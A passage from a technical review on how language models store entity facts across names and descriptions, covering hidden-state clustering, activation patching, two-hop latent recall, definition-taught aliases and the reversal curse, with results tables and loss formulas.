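GPT-2's score of 0.66 on varied names is only slightly better than the 0.61 scored by FastText, an older system that gives each word one fixed vector whatever the context. A second baseline, which gave each distinct name its own random vector, scored 0.41 because repeated mentions of the same name were always grouped together. The evidence that the larger models group different names for one entity is that they scored much higher than both baselines.

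### What else could produce the clusters?

In the invented example, Pelé's F1 was 0.89 even though his birth name was in the wrong cluster every time. An entity's score can be high despite errors on a rare name if its common name is clustered correctly. Scoring each name separately and reporting how often the rare ones are in the right cluster would be more informative.

The sentence around a name may also reveal the entity. If a report describes "Taugrés" losing a basketball league match in Spain, a model can narrow down what the name refers to even if it has never seen the name before. The results for ambiguous names show that this effect is strong, since context alone puts the same string in different clusters. Context could also put two unfamiliar names in the same cluster without any stored link between them. The question "Where was Edson Arantes do Nascimento born?" gives the model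 far fewer clues. A useful control would be to replace the real name with an invented one and see whether the new state is still in the entity's cluster, but Sakata and colleagues don't report such a test.

Another problem is that Sakata and colleagues used the entity labels to simplify the hidden states. They reduced each state in Llama-2 7B from 4,096 numbers to 20 with linear discriminant analysis, which finds the directions that best separate labelled groups. The labels were the entities, so the procedure was given the information that "Saski Baskonia" and "Taugrés" belonged together. Sakata and colleagues describe separate training and test data for a classifier that identified entities with an F1 of about 0.9, but not for the clustering.

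The reduction can't explain the whole result, because it gave a score of only 0.64 on the last layer of the same model. But two states can agree in 20 directions chosen for this purpose and differ in many others that affect which MLP keys they match. A stronger test would choose the directions without using any sentence that mentions "Taugrés", then check whether the state for "Taugrés" is close to the one for Saski Baskonia. Holding out only some of the sentences that mention "Taugrés" wouldn't be enough.

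Timing is the hardest problem for inferring shared storage from the clusters. The scores for varied names rise over the first eight layers, and early MLP layers are also where Geva and colleagues found the model adding associations. The clusters could form because both names trigger one lookup or because two lookups return the same associations, and clustering can't show which.

Finding information in a hidden state also does not prove that the model uses it. In *Slot Machines* (2026), models read lists of characters and their traits. Classifiers could detect Alice's trait in the hidden states of Bob, the next character, but replacing those states had almost no effect on whether the model reported Alice's trait. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) reports that final-layer states that looked similar still led to different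 predictions when the researchers swapped them.

Sakata and colleagues tried to connect the clusters to behaviour. They asked Llama-2 7B when organisations were founded and where they had their headquarters, using several names for each. The most common answer accounted for an average of 71% of responses for 20 organisations with similar names, and 39% for 20 with very different names. They took this as support for the idea that mixed-up states cause inconsistent answers. But they chose the two groups by spelling, so the result mostly repeats what RedirectQA found about dissimilar names. Some of the inconsistent answers were also close. The model dated the "Holy Cross Brothers" to 1847 and the "Brothers of Holy Cross" to 1845, so both names may have led to roughly the right period without reliably retrieving one exact date.

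In a more direct test, they inserted the hidden state of a name into the question "Does X refer to A or B?", at the position of X. Llama-2 13B chose the right entity about 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so the state evidently helps the model identify the entity. However, the correlation between accuracy on an entity and its F1 score was only 0.18, and for a name like "San Diego" the model could succeed by matching the state to the spelling of the option.

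### Swapping hidden states between prompts

*Activation patching*, which swaps internal states between prompts, can show what a model's answer depends on. For example, a researcher can replace the state for "France" in one prompt about capitals with the state for "Japan" from another. If the model then answers "Tokyo", the state at the name determined which country's capital it gave. Agarwal (2026), in *Relation Before Entity*, used this method on four models with roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters.

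This worked 90–100% of the time in early and middle layers, while swapping the states at the last position in the prompt worked only about 2% of the time in those layers. The pattern reversed in the late layers, as expected, since attention has by then carried the answer forward. The success in the middle layers is more informative than in the very first layers, where swapping the state is almost the same as changing the word, because by the middle layers the model has had time to process the name.

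A state taken from one question can also work in another. Wang and Xu (2025), in *Functional Abstraction of Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, swapped subjects' states in Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B. The swap had largely the same effect as changing the name in the text, even when the state came from a prompt about another relation.

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Prompt Reuse of Entity-Replacement Responses*, used a more demanding measure and found less complete transfer. In one example, they replaced the software name "SLIB" with "JDeveloper" in a question about its programming language and recorded how the hidden states changed. They could then add that change, halfway through the network, to a question about who developed SLIB, and test whether it shifted the model's preference between possible answers as much as typing "JDeveloper" would have. Compared with predicting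 no shift, the transferred change removed 38–51% of the error in Qwen and Llama models, in their basic prompt format. Changes recorded from neutral prompts such as "Tell me about X" removed 39–45% in the two larger models. Much of what a name contributes therefore seems independent of the question, though a large part doesn't transfer.

All of these experiments swapped one entity for another. *Before the Word* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) comes closest to swapping two names for the same entity. It took the states produced by a description of a common object and inserted them into a prompt asking for the object's name. In three small models, this made the right noun more likely than inserting states from descriptions of other objects did. But the effect was clearest when the inserted states covered the whole description, which is close to pasting in the description itself. Inserting a single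 state halfway through the network had only a weak effect.

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that directly swaps the internal states for two names of the same entity. Such a swap would need careful design, because if a model gives Pelé's birthplace correctly under both names, exchanging their states should leave the answer unchanged whether the model has one record or two. Researchers would learn more by disabling the MLP contributions that supply "Três Corações" under "Pelé" and checking whether the answer also disappears under his birth name. They could also test the clusters directly by copying only the 20 clustering numbers from "Saski Baskonia" to "Taugrés" and checking whether the model's answers about the club improve.

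### How training ties facts to a name

Text that follows "Pelé" and text that follows his birth name often concern the same things, so giving the two names similar states would help the model predict both. Training would therefore favor similar states, but only if the model sees both names in enough informative text.

In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments with invented biographies, the training text strongly affected how the model stored facts. When the biographies varied in wording and sentence order, the preceding sentence no longer revealed a person's employer. The person's name became the most reliable clue, so the model learned to link the employer to the name. Replacing pronouns with the person's full name also made facts easier to retrieve.

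This suggests that a model ties a fact to whichever name regularly appears in text that states it. An article might give Pelé's birth name once at the start and then call him "Pelé" throughout, which would give the model much more practice with the nickname. But each of Allen-Zhu and Li's people had only one name, so their experiments can't show whether a model could use a second name to recall facts it learned under the first.

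To study this in ordinary text, researchers need to know every place where an entity appears, whatever the text calls it. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) provides a training collection with this information. It marks about 400 million mentions of more than 7 million entities in English Wikipedia, using Wikipedia's hyperlinks, an entity linker, and a coreference system, which works out what expressions like "he" and "the team" refer to. In an article about the quarterback Josh Allen, for example, the markings distinguish a "Buffalo" that refers to his football team, the Buffalo Bills, from one that refers to the city. The models never see these markings during training.

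Searching for a list of aliases is a poor substitute for the LMEnt markings. As the number of retrieved passages grew, the share that mentioned the intended entity fell to 27% for the case-insensitive search that included aliases, but stayed above 97% with the markings.

Gottesman and colleagues trained 12 models with 170 million to 1 billion parameters on the collection and saved thousands of intermediate versions, so they could compare the text each version had been trained on with the questions it could answer. The number of passages mentioning both the subject and the answer predicted accuracy better than the number mentioning the subject alone. The first number is closer to a count of how often the text states a fact, which Nishida and colleagues' frequency analysis did not include.

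How the text named the entities also mattered. For facts whose subject and answer appeared together in more than 1,000 passages, the 1-billion-parameter model tended to do better when a larger share of those passages named both explicitly. The difference was smaller for less frequent facts and absent for the rarest, where the text almost always used explicit names.

This is a correlation, and Gottesman and colleagues counted both pronouns and aliases such as "the 47th president" as implicit mentions. Pronouns could account for the entire difference, in which case it would not be evidence about aliases. Gottesman and colleagues propose testing the effect directly by replacing implicit mentions with explicit ones and retraining. To test how facts are stored, one could also remove every passage that states a fact alongside a particular alias, while leaving the alias in other passages. If the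 retrained model still gave the fact under that alias, it would have had to learn the connection from the remaining text.

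## Can a model reach an entity's facts from a description or a newly taught alias?

A model that has never seen a fact stated under some alias could still recall it by first working out which entity the alias refers to. This is *two-hop recall*. Descriptions usually require it too. Few texts are likely to state Pelé's birthplace next to the phrase "the only man to win three World Cups", so a model that gives his birthplace from that description has probably identified Pelé first. Researchers call the intermediate entity, here Pelé, the *bridge entity*.

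Take the question "In which town was the only man to win three World Cups born?" A model that is allowed to reason in writing can first write "The only man to win three World Cups is Pelé" and then "Pelé was born in Três Corações". Once the name is in the text, the model processes it from the first layer upwards like any other name, so the birthplace is only one hop away. If the model must answer immediately, the name never appears in the text. The hidden state at the end of the description then has to represent Pelé partway through the network, so that the remaining layers can supply the town.

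Some descriptions are so common that they work like names. Greenblatt (2026) excluded phrases like "17th US president" from the two-hop test in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* because a model can read that one almost directly as "Andrew Johnson".

### Recognising people without their names

*ShadowBench* (Maharjan and Liu, 2026) tests whether models can recall facts about a person from a description. Each question gives one fact about "the subject", with the name and gendered pronouns removed, and the model has to pick which of four other facts is about the same person. In a question about Jeff Bezos, the subject founded the space company Blue Origin in 2000, and the right option describes the founder and former chief executive of Amazon. The wrong options describe people of the same gender and similar fame, from within 25 years of the subject, because models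 had used pronouns and dates to eliminate options in earlier versions.

As a control, Maharjan and Liu put the name back into the question. They drew people from technology, tennis and acting, and compared the most popular tenth on Wikipedia with the least popular tenth that still had a reasonably long article. Here are the percentages of right answers with the name and then without it (guessing would give 25%):

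| People | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology, well known | 70.7 → 54.0 | 74.5 → 62.0 | 97.6 → 92.5 | 98.8 → 96.1 |
| Technology, little known | 42.5 → 40.0 | 56.7 → 56.7 | 89.1 → 76.6 | 91.6 → 80.7 |
| Tennis, well known | 52.0 → 40.5 | 58.0 → 47.8 | 93.4 → 87.3 | 93.4 → 88.1 |
| Tennis, little known | 37.9 → 37.2 | 56.6 → 53.6 | 85.1 → 78.0 | 84.8 → 79.1 |
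| Acting, well known | 64.8 → 52.0 | 54.1 → 44.0 | 96.8 → 95.4 | 99.1 → 98.5 |
| Acting, little known | 33.6 → 31.0 | 40.3 → 41.0 | 77.6 → 56.9 | 78.4 → 61.7 |

GPT-5.4 and Claude lost the most on little-known actors, by 20.6 and 16.7 points. The small models lost almost nothing there, but only because their scores were already low. Llama-3-8B was barely above guessing even with the name.

Maharjan and Liu's table doesn't support their general claims that both GPT-5.4 and Claude show a gap of over 20% and that the name is a "mandatory retrieval trigger". Without the name, GPT-5.4 lost more than 20 points in one group out of six, and Claude in none. Claude's largest drop exceeds 20% only when measured as a share of its score with the name. On famous actors, Claude lost 0.6 points and still got 98.5% right, so the name wasn't mandatory.

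The frontier models and Qwen3-8B also wrote out their reasoning in this test, so they could identify the person, write down the name, and then choose the option that fitted it. Maharjan and Liu took 50 questions that Qwen3-8B had previously got right and told it not to mention the name in its reasoning. Its accuracy fell to 63%. Accuracy could only fall on these questions, and the odd instruction may have distracted the model, but the size of the drop suggests that writing the name helped.

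A failure on this test is much weaker evidence about storage than it seems. Suppose a model has a single record of an actress's birthplace, which it can reach from every name she has used. Asked for the birthplace of "the subject" who starred in some obscure television film, it will still fail if it never learned that she was in the film. It will also fail if it can name the film when given the actress but can't name the actress when given the film, which is the reversal curse discussed in the next section. The control catches neither problem, because it checks only whether the model can get from her name to her birthplace.

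A better analysis would count only the questions where the model had named the right person from the clue. Maharjan and Liu's prompt asks the model to identify the person before choosing an option, so its reasoning should contain the information, but they report only overall accuracy for this comparison. (They also ran the test on models after unlearning, which a later section covers.)

### A record in the wrong layer

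A model can identify the right entity and still fail to recall a fact about it, because a standard transformer runs through its layers once, in order. Geva and colleagues found that early MLP layers add much of what a model knows about a named subject. If the hidden state for a description of Pelé comes to represent him only in the middle layers, it has already passed the early layers that would have responded to his name.

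Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, showed how this can happen in a small model. They trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on an artificial world of 2,000 entities with 20 random facts each. The training data also contained two-hop questions, the equivalent of "Where was Barack's wife born?" They set aside 5% of the facts. The model learned these individually, like the rest, but no two-hop question in the training data used them.

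After about 14,000 training steps, the model had learned its training data almost perfectly but correctly answered no more than 9.2% of new two-hop questions built from the ordinary facts. Wang and colleagues kept training for roughly 50 times as long, and accuracy on those questions rose to nearly 100%, a delayed improvement known as *grokking*. On two-hop questions built from the set-aside facts, accuracy was still zero after 2 million steps, even though the model could recall each of those facts individually.

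Tracing the model's hidden states showed why. The layers up to layer 5 found the bridge entity, and the layers above looked up the fact about it. The upper layers have their own weights and can't retrieve facts stored in the lower layers' weights, so the model needed a second copy of each fact in the upper layers. Training encouraged the model to store that copy only for facts that had appeared as the second hop of a training question.

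Storing facts twice still takes less storage than memorising every answer. With F facts and φ two-hop training questions per fact, a model that memorises every answer has to store (1 + φ)F items, while one that keeps a copy of the facts at each depth needs at most 2F. In the main experiment F was 38,000 and φ was 7.2, which gives about 312,000 items against at most 76,000. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model slowly shifts to storing facts twice because training favours simpler solutions.

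The three pictures from the start of the report don't include this kind of separate storage. The entity has only one name, but the model stores the same fact twice, with one copy used when the name appears in the text and the other when the model reaches the entity through another fact. Changing one copy doesn't necessarily change the other.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the same kind of model more closely in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*. They found that a set-aside fact could serve as the first hop but never as the second. They also swapped hidden states between different routes to one entity. An everyday equivalent would be to take the question "Who is the mayor of the capital of France?" and replace the state for "the capital of France" with the state for "the birthplace of Édith Piaf", which is also Paris. Early in training, the swap usually spoiled the answer. As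 the model got better at new two-hop questions, the swap increasingly left the answer intact.

So in this small model, different descriptions of an entity came to produce interchangeable states. Separate records for each description can't easily explain that, because the model also answered combinations of description and question it had never seen. This is about the clearest evidence of shared storage so far, though it comes from a model trained on an artificial world with plenty of two-hop practice.

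Zhang and colleagues also explain that without that practice, the upper layers only convert answers into output. On a one-hop question, the lower layers have already found the answer by layer 5, and a simple linear formula reproduces the upper layers' conversion almost perfectly. The upper layers therefore never learn to look up the set-aside facts.

To fix this, they used a *looped* model, which passes its hidden states through the same layers twice. It succeeded on every type of two-hop question, including those where a set-aside fact came second. Because both passes use the same weights, the model can use one copy of a fact for either hop. The double storage therefore resulted from the original model's architecture.

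Large language models may not behave like this. *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) also found, in an artificial world, that the second-hop query must have appeared in the model's training. But it cautions that real models have much richer knowledge and probably combine it differently.

### Facts that a model learned separately

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024, revised 2025) studied the question in ordinary language models. They invented 693 chains of two facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", and fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on them, with 30 wordings of each question. For 450 chains, the training also included two-hop questions like "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", to teach the models how to combine facts. For the other 243, the models learned the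 two facts separately and were then tested on the two-hop questions.

All four models did well on the test questions with written reasoning but performed at chance without it. When answering directly, the two models whose probabilities Balesni and colleagues could measure gave the right city about the same probability as a city taken from another question.

Wang and colleagues' work suggests one explanation, that "Hay was born in Showing" was stored too early in the network to be of use. Balesni and colleagues tested this by training only layers 0 to 12 of Llama on the marriages and only layers 12 to 24 on the birthplaces, so that the facts would be available in the right order. Accuracy stayed near zero. They also point out that if order were the only problem and facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half of the chains should have worked without any intervention.

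They suspect a mismatch between hidden states instead. Learning that Russ is married to Hay trains the model to produce a hidden state that makes it output "Hay". The model recalls Hay's birthplace from the state it has after reading "Hay", which may be quite different.

The models did better, with accuracy above zero, when both facts were in the same training document. But this isn't good evidence of two-hop recall. As Balesni and colleagues note, "Showing" then comes after "Russ" in the text, so the model can learn to connect them directly. It may therefore have stored a separate record under the description.

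Their last experiment is more informative about existing records. They taught Llama 3 8B invented facts about real things, such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala", then asked two-hop questions like who created Nadia's favourite language. Across 17 sets of facts, the model recalled the new facts over 99% of the time and answered about 65% of questions that named the real thing. It answered roughly 20% of the two-hop questions without writing anything before the answer, which was clearly above chance.

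"Nadia's favourite programming language" is in effect a new description of Scala. No training text had paired it with the name of Scala's creator, so the model can't have stored the creator separately under that description. When it answered correctly without guessing, it must have used what it already knew about Scala. This rules out strictly separate storage for at least some facts. But the new description worked less than a third as often as the name "Scala".

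In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) took the hidden state that a model has after reading an entity's name in a neutral sentence, such as "This is about Japan", and inserted it at the end of a description of the same entity. Inserting it in early and middle layers let the model answer 60–90% as many two-hop questions as it could when the question contained the name. Inserting it in late layers didn't help, because the lookup had already begun.

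After ordinary fine-tuning on a new fact, such as a person's change of citizenship to Japan, the model answered "Japan" when asked. But its internal state at the end of the phrase "the country of citizenship of [person]" was no closer to its state for "Japan" than before. Replacing that state with the one for the new entity's name raised Qwen2.5-7B's two-hop accuracy from 21–28% to 54–55%, with no change to the weights. So the model still had usable facts about Japan but wasn't reaching them from the description.

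Shi then added a term to the training objective to close this gap:

L = ‖h(d) − e(o)‖² / ‖e(o)‖²

Here h(d) is the hidden state at the end of the description d, and e(o) is the original model's state at the same layer after reading the entity's name o. The term is zero when the two states are identical, so training pushes h(d) toward e(o). Another term keeps the hidden states for the same descriptions of other people unchanged. None of the training text contained a two-hop question.

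On the test with invented people and real things, this raised Llama-3-8B's score from 17% to 49%, compared with 67% when the real thing was named. Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 11% to 41%, compared with 66% with the name. A model can therefore reach most of the facts from a description that it can reach from a name, if their hidden states are similar enough. But Shi had to force this similarity, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary pretraining produces it.

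### Newer models

Frontier models have become much better at two-hop recall without written reasoning. Greenblatt tested them on questions like "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. GPT-4 got 9.7% of the two-hop questions right, Claude Opus 4 got 31%, and Gemini 3 Pro got 60%. Always giving the most common answer would score below 5%.

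The two higher scores come from prompts that made the model count from 1 to 300 before answering, which adds tokens to compute over but no useful information. Without the counting, Opus 4 scored 17% and Gemini 46%. Greenblatt couldn't switch off Gemini's reasoning entirely, so he counted any answer that came back with reasoning as wrong. There is a small chance that Gemini sometimes reasoned without returning the reasoning, which would have inflated its score.

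By September 2026, *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* put that model's limit at around four or five hops, even with some fairly rare facts, compared with two or three for GPT-5.6 Sol. The post suggests that looping may be responsible, since it would give a model several chances to retrieve facts from its early layers. This would fit Zhang and colleagues' results, but it is a guess about how the model works.

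The bridge in many of Greenblatt's questions is a number, which has almost no aliases. The questions show that newer models can chain facts together internally, but not whether those models treat a person's description and name alike. ShadowBench's results for little-known actors suggest that identifying an obscure person remains hard even with reasoning.

### Teaching an alias by definition

An experimenter can also invent an alias and define it. If a model has learned only that "xyz" means Cleopatra, it can't have a separate record of xyz's occupation. If it still names the occupation more often than guessing would, it must be using what it had already learned about Cleopatra.

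Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, gave 4,000 famous people random strings as aliases. They fine-tuned the 2.8-billion-parameter version of Pythia on definitions, in the style of "Define xyz Cleopatra", and on questions such as "What did xyz do?", always in separate documents. Instead of the word "Define", they used two random tags, one only for true definitions and the other only for false ones.

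The model answered a held-out question about an alias better when it had seen a true definition of the alias than when it had seen no definition. However, it had also trained on five other answers about the same alias, and someone's century of birth is strong evidence of their century of death.

In the next stage, Krasheninnikov and colleagues gave the model true definitions of new aliases but no questions about them. It then did better on questions about the aliases whose definitions carried the previously reliable tag. The tag could affect the answers only if the definitions did too, so the model was using an alias to reach facts it had learned under another name. The effect was small, and the answers to several questions, such as those about gender, are easy to guess.

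In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) set a harder task that required the model to act on a fact. They fine-tuned models on descriptions of seven invented chatbots, for example that "Pangolin" answers in German. Other documents said that a company called Latent had released Pangolin. They then asked the model how "Latent's AI assistant" would reply to a question, and the model had to reply in German.

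When the prompt used an alias, the best model, LLaMA-13B, scored 9% across the seven chatbots. When the prompt gave the chatbot's own name, GPT-3 scored 17% after training on 300 paraphrases of each description, and no more than 6% after training that repeated one wording. GPT-3 without any of this training scored 2%. These figures come from different models and training mixtures, so the gap between 9% and 17% is only a rough measure of how much the alias lowered scores. But for one version of the prompt, GPT-3 models answered in German most of the time, which is hard to explain unless they had connected Latent's assistant with Pangolin.

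Both experiments used models that are now very old, so their low scores are weak evidence of what a current model could do. Shi's results also suggest that fine-tuning contributed to the low scores. Training on a definition may teach a model to output "Cleopatra" after "xyz" without making its hidden state for "xyz" resemble the one for "Cleopatra".

Word order in the definition also mattered. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues put the alias after the person's name, as in "Cleopatra xyz", the model did very poorly at identifying whom the alias stood for. A biography that opens with "Edson Arantes do Nascimento, known as Pelé" puts the birth name first, which is the order that helps a model later answer questions that use that name.

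## Why does training on "A is B" not teach "B is A", and what do the repairs change?

A biography that opens with "Edson Arantes do Nascimento, known as Pelé" trains a model to predict the nickname from the birth name, but not the birth name from the nickname. Models usually don't learn the second direction on their own, a failure researchers call the *reversal curse*.

The reversal curse also affects ordinary facts. A model that completes "Pelé was born in" correctly may be unable to name a footballer born in Três Corações. Someone searching a database could find the same row from either the man or the town, so the failure suggests that a language model stores each direction separately. This doesn't imply that it also stores facts separately under each name, because a model could have one record of Pelé's birthplace that all his names reach and still have no way to get from the town to the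 man.

The reversal curse matters for aliases too. If the training text always puts the nickname "Pelé" before the birth name, the model may be unable to recall the nickname when given the birth name. It may then fail to give his birthplace when asked under the birth name, even if it has stored the birthplace under "Pelé".

### Invented celebrities and real parents

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named this failure in *The Reversal Curse*. To be sure a model had seen each fact in only one order, they used GPT-4 to invent celebrities, each with a unique description. Daphne Barrington, for example, is the director of "A Journey Through Time". The training text gave the name first for 30 celebrities and the description first for another 30, with 30 wordings of each fact. A third group of 30 appeared in both orders, so the model could learn that such facts can be reversed.

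They fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, on these sentences and then questioned it in both directions:

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50.0% is lower than the 96.7% partly because a whole description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name.

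A model could score zero even if training had made the right name more likely, but not likely enough to be the model's answer. Berglund and colleagues therefore compared the probability of the right name with that of a random name from the same data. They found no significant difference in any of the three training runs for each of four sizes of GPT-3. Training the smallest model on about ten times as much data didn't help either.

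But when the prompt stated the fact, even the smallest GPT-3 model could reverse it at least 96% of the time, and the larger ones always could. So the models can infer "B is A" from "A is B" when the sentence is in the prompt, but not when they have only seen it in training.

In the same work, Berglund and colleagues tested GPT-4 on real people. They asked it for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it was right 79% of the time, which gave them 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When they then asked it to name a child of each of these parents, it named the celebrity in only 33% of cases, even though one success in ten tries was enough. For example, GPT-4 correctly named Tom Cruise's mother as Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but couldn't name her son. The reverse questions covered only pairs that GPT-4 had already got right in the other direction, so the fair comparison is 100% against 33%, a larger gap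 than the 79% against 33% that people often quote.

This evidence is harder to interpret than the experiment with invented people. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how often GPT-4's training text mentioned the parent first, and OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 not to answer questions about private individuals. But the Llama-1 models, which had no such training, were also much worse at naming the child than the parent.

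### Why next-token training works in one direction

Training lowers a *loss*, a number that measures how badly the model predicted the text. For the sentence "A is B", the loss is:

L = −log p(A) − log p(is | A) − log p(B | A is)

When a model trains on "A is B", each term in the loss measures how well it predicts a piece of text from the text before it, so B is predicted from A. No term contains p(A | B is), the probability of answering A after reading "B is", so training on this sentence does not teach the model to increase that probability.

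Berglund and colleagues suggest that training on "A is B" may add information about B to the model's representation of A without adding information about A to its representation of B. Updating both would be sensible, but they call the weight update "myopic" because it depends only on predicting B from A now, not on having to predict A from B later. The lookup interpretation of MLP layers leads to the same expectation, since there is no reason for the hidden state for "Três Corações" to match a key that responds to "Pelé".

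*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyses the asymmetry in a one-layer transformer with fixed attention. Everything this model learns is stored in a grid of numbers, with a column for each word it can read and a row for each word it can produce. Training on "Alice's husband is Bob" raises the number in Alice's column and Bob's row, but answering "Who is Bob's wife?" uses the number in Bob's column and Alice's row. Ma and colleagues prove that, after training in the forward direction only, Alice's score for that question is exactly the same as that of every other wife in the data.

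*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) attributes the failure to word order rather than to models not understanding that relations such as "husband of" and "wife of" are opposites. Its tests used artificial facts to separate these two possible causes. When the training data contained both orders, the model was almost equally accurate in both directions.

### Recall that starts from a name

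Multiple-choice questions give a surprisingly different picture. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned several chat models on Berglund's celebrities and tested them with both open questions and questions with four options. These are the results for Llama 3 8B:

| Order in training | Question | Open question | Four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | Describe the named person | 94.4% | 71.8% |
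| Name first | Name the described person | 2.7% | 78.3% |
| Description first | Describe the named person | 4.9% | 28.1% |
| Description first | Name the described person | 86.1% | 31.4% |

The scores for open questions are the share of the correct answer's words that appeared in the reply. Guessing on the four-option questions would give 25%.

The model showed the usual reversal curse on open questions. But on multiple-choice questions, it did well in both directions on facts it had learned name first and badly in both directions on facts it had learned description first. In the last row, it could usually supply a person's name without options but could barely pick the same name out of four.

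To explain this, Lin and colleagues propose that models start recalling a fact from a name whenever the question contains one. When they asked four models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing an option, the fact had a name as its subject 70% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the kind of question. Starting from a name works for facts learned name first, because the model can go through the four names, recall what each person did, and pick the match, but for facts learned description first, the model recalls nothing useful from the names.

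Two changes to the training failed to remove this tendency. Extending training on description-first sentences from 3 passes over the data to 20 left the multiple-choice scores near chance, and adding solved multiple-choice questions helped only with the people in those questions. The experiments didn't include the leading closed models of the time.

Newer models still have a milder version of the problem. Calderon and colleagues, in their study separating stored facts from recalled ones, also compared questions that followed the order of the Wikipedia passage with questions that reversed it. Without written reasoning, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts in the original order and 74% in reverse. Twelve of the 13 models did worse in reverse. These gaps are far smaller than the one for invented celebrities, presumably because many facts on Wikipedia also appear elsewhere in the opposite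 order.

In multiple-choice form, the reverse questions were no harder than the forward ones, and nine models did better on them. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the association in both directions but have trouble recalling one of them. Lin and colleagues' results point to another explanation. Suppose a question asks which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club and offers Oasis as an option. A model can start from "Oasis", recall the club, and match it to the question. This requires only the forward record, so correct multiple-choice answers aren't good evidence that a reverse record exists.

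Reasoning before answering cut GPT-5's gap from 9 points to 2. Calderon and colleagues think reasoning helps the model find facts it has stored. It could also let the model think of likely bands and check each one in the forward direction, in which case the model would again not need a reverse record.

### What happens when each entity has its own symbol

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, asked whether transformers are incapable of learning reversal or whether names interfere. They first removed the names and gave each entity its own vector, as in the own-symbol method that Heinzerling and Inui tested. Each fact consisted of a subject, a relation and an object.

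The data had six pairs of opposite relations. For one group of entities, the model saw every fact in both directions, so it could learn which relations were opposites. For another group, it saw each fact in one direction, chosen at random, and was tested on the other.

Wang and Sun scored the answers by *mean reciprocal rank*. A correct answer that the model ranks first scores 1, one that it ranks second scores 1/2, one that it ranks fourth scores 1/4, and so on:

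MRR = (1/n) × Σ 1/rank(i)

Here n is the number of questions and rank(i) is the position of the right answer to question i. Three answers ranked first, second and fourth would give about 0.58.

Standard transformers with 1 to 18 layers scored between 0.81 and 0.98 on reversed facts that never appeared in their training data. Each score is the model's best at any point in 3 million training steps, which slightly overstates performance, but guessing among thousands of entities would score close to zero. Learning a fact in one direction enabled the models to answer in the other, as one would expect from a single record.

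Wang and Sun then gave each entity a two-token name, like a first name and a surname, and ten entities shared each token. With these names, standard next-token training gave 0.0% accuracy on the reversed facts, however deep the model was. Wang and Sun propose two causes for this failure.

They call the first *inconsistency*. It is the mismatch that Balesni and colleagues suspected in two-hop recall. Learning that Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone shapes the upper-layer state that produces her name, but a question about her husband starts from the lower-layer state that reading her name produces. When each entity has a single symbol, the model reads and predicts the same vector.

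The other cause is interference between similar names, which Wang and Sun call *entanglement*. Take the last MLP layer involved in recognising a name. It builds the representation of an entity a by adding up value vectors v(i), each multiplied by a number α(i) that says how strongly a's name activates unit i. The representation of another entity b uses the same value vectors with its own activations β(i):

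a = Σ α(i) v(i)  and  b = Σ β(i) v(i)

Suppose one training step involves both entities. Let g(a) and g(b) be the gradients, the directions in which changing each representation would raise the loss, and let η be the step size. Training adjusts the shared value vectors, and if the activations stay fixed, a changes by:

Δa = −η‖α‖² g(a) − η(α·β) g(b)

The first term is the correction meant for a, and the second is a correction meant for b. The size of the second term depends on α·β, which measures how much the two names activate the same units. For example, suppose a's name activates units 1 and 2 and b's name activates units 2 and 3, all with strength 1. Then ‖α‖² is 2 and α·β is 1, so for every two parts of its own correction, a also receives one part of b's. If the names activated no units in common, a would receive only its own correction.

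The representations of two Brazilian footballers called Edson would probably overlap in this way just because they share a first name. Wang and Sun see no harm in related entities having similar representations, but they worry that overlap caused only by spelling can disrupt learning.

To test the first cause, they changed what the model had to predict. The upper layers had to produce the vector that the lower layers form from the name "Mary Stone", rather than the tokens of the name. Their output had to be closer to that vector than to the vectors of other entities in the same training batch. This design, which predicts at the level of concepts, is a form of *joint-embedding predictive architecture* (JEPA). It made substantial reversal possible where standard training had failed completely.

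The results also fit the second cause. Performance fell when Wang and Sun added layers, through which the interference can build up, and when more entities shared each token in their names. In deeper models it could drop almost to zero once 20 entities shared each token. Widening the hidden states from 768 to 1,280 numbers helped a little. Replacing an MLP layer with a *memory layer*, which has a very large number of units but activates only a few at a time, helped much more. The memory layer had almost the same number of parameters as the wide layers it was compared with, so extra capacity doesn't explain its advantage. But a memory layer didn't help a model that still predicted names token by token, so inconsistency seems to be the main obstacle.

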